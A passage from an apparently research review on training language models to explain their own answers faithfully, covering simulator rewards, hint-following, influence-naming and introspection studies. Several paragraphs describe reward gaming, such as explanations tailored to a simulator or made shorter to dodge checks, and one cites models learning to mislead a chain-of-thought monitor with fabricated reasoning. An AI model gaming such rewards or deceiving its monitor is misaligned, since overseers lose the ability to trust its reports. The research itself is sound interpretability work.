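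The gains were much smaller when the second prompt was a related question rather than the same question without a hint. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but not at all on MMLU. On two datasets, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the chain of thought, so better explanations weren't the reason. On the other two, the chain of thought's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other.

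### How far the training carries over

The skill gpt-oss-120b learned extended to hints it hadn't seen in training. In a smaller model trained on MMLU questions, the skill also extended to new subjects, with improvements of 28 to 47 points on science questions, moral judgments and medical exams. But Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and the more general questions.

Hints that argue against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect, were another exception. Training on hints that favor an answer raised Qwen3-235B's score on such hints from 34 to 72 percent. Training on hints against an answer raised the corresponding score only from 53 to 57 percent on new questions, although the model had learned its training examples perfectly. A model can therefore learn to admit that it chose an answer because of a hint without learning to admit that it avoided one because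 of a hint. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' known difficulties with negation may explain the smaller gain.

Cheah and colleagues trained explanations without a simulator. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and rewarded its explanation for mentioning the insertion if and only if the answer had changed. For example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is added to the question. Its explanation should then mention the secrecy.

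The correlation between how much an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for inserted words and 0.66 for opinions in Llama 3.1 8B, and to 0.40 and 0.61 in Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to new datasets but barely to the other kind of insertion, where the highest correlation was 0.18, for Llama trained on single words and tested on opinions. Supervised training on yes-or-no questions about influence taught the models to recognize it, but they often still wrote in their explanations that the word had no effect.

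Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a simpler target. For each text that a model classified, they hid one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

I(w) = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without w).

The model was then trained to name the word with the largest effect on its answer. Other versions had to hide or replace that word so that the answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if following it changed the answer.

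On tweets that the larger of two models labeled as positive or negative, this success rate rose from 14 to 26 percent for naming a word, from 11 to 20 percent for hiding one and from 30 to 60 percent for replacing one. The low rates for the first two are partly unavoidable, because removing even the most influential word often leaves the answer unchanged. Training on one style of explanation also helped with the others. Only naming words improved reliably on new tasks, with gains of 7.2 points on a logic task and 4.4 points on news topics after training on tweets.

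Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned tricks for passing the test. The trained model named words such as "hate" and "love" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it wasn't using a fixed list. It may still have become better at guessing which words usually matter for a given task, which a person could also do.

### Describing the old model or the new one

Training an explanation can also change the behavior that it is supposed to explain. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training and never updated the labels, so their models may have learned to describe an earlier version of themselves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint or other cue, using labels from the original model throughout. A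 second term in the loss penalized the model for changing its behavior:

L = −log p(explanation) + λ KL(original answers ‖ current answers),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The model's behavior still drifted and sometimes contradicted the labels. In those cases, its explanations matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments about Reddit posts, and 63 percent for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. If the model had only imitated its training labels, its explanations should have matched its old behavior. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better.

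The researchers also copied internal activity from one prompt into another. In the model trained with the penalty, the changes that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty came to use some of the same computation for its answers and explanations.

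In another test, the researchers trained the model to answer nonsense questions but gave it no explanations for them. It correctly described its own behavior 90.5 percent of the time on those questions and 79.8 percent of the time on new ones. A version that had not been trained on nonsense questions did no better than chance at describing the first model's behavior.

This is some of the best evidence that training can give a model usable information about itself, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that models only imitate human explanations. It is compatible with the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who found no self-prediction advantage on more varied edits. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, and each answer followed a fixed form, such as "The response would change to B," so the models didn't have to work out which part of the prompt had mattered.

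### Explanations written for the simulator

A predictive score rewards any text that helps the simulator predict the model's answer to a related question, even if the text isn't a reason for the original answer. One of Hase and Potts's examples comes close to this. The model was asked whether it made sense for a parent to stop taking a son camping because he had learned to swim. The related question was about a son who could not swim. The model rejected both arguments, but before training, its chain of thought on the first question led the simulator to predict that it would accept the second argument. After training, the chain of thought added that a boy didn't need to be able to swim to go camping.

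This correctly predicts the model's next answer but is irrelevant to a boy who already knows how to swim. The training seems to have taught the model to anticipate a follow-up question. One could also defend the remark as part of a general view the model applied in both cases, that swimming has nothing to do with camping. The predictive score can't distinguish these possibilities.

A model could also raise its score by behaving more predictably, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets. That may be useful, but it isn't evidence of better explanations. Hase and Potts partly guard against this by comparing the simulator with one given only the answer, and by training the model to keep its original answers to many of the altered questions.

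*Why2Speak* (2026) found a clearer case of a reward that models could earn without becoming more faithful. The study rewarded a model when disturbing its chain of thought changed its decision. The model could earn this reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text said. Faithfulness did not measurably improve, and repeated training runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards. The reward measured dependence on the reasoning rather than a simulator's success, so the result only suggests that predictive scores could have a similar problem.

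Cheah and colleagues checked whether their models had learned two shortcuts in training. The models did not start copying more of the prompt, which would have made them more likely to mention the inserted word. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they judged the insertion unimportant. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the word by mistake, but they also give readers less information.

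Hase and Potts's reward probably gives a model less incentive to deceive than training that punishes bad reasons. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to mislead it with fabricated reasoning. Such a model gains by hiding what it did. Hase and Potts's reward instead favors revealing to the simulator that the model followed the professor, and it doesn't penalize the model for having done so. A developer who also penalized following the professor would bring back the incentive to hide it.

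None of these training studies asked people to predict a model's answers from its new explanations or to rate how satisfying they were, so it is unclear whether the explanations would help human readers as much as they help simulators. Explanations are also limited in what they can anticipate. When Hase and Potts put the hint only in the second prompt, the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it, without knowing which hint it would get. It guessed, sometimes discussing a note that marked the answer when the second prompt contained a professor's opinion, and its explanations did not help the simulator.
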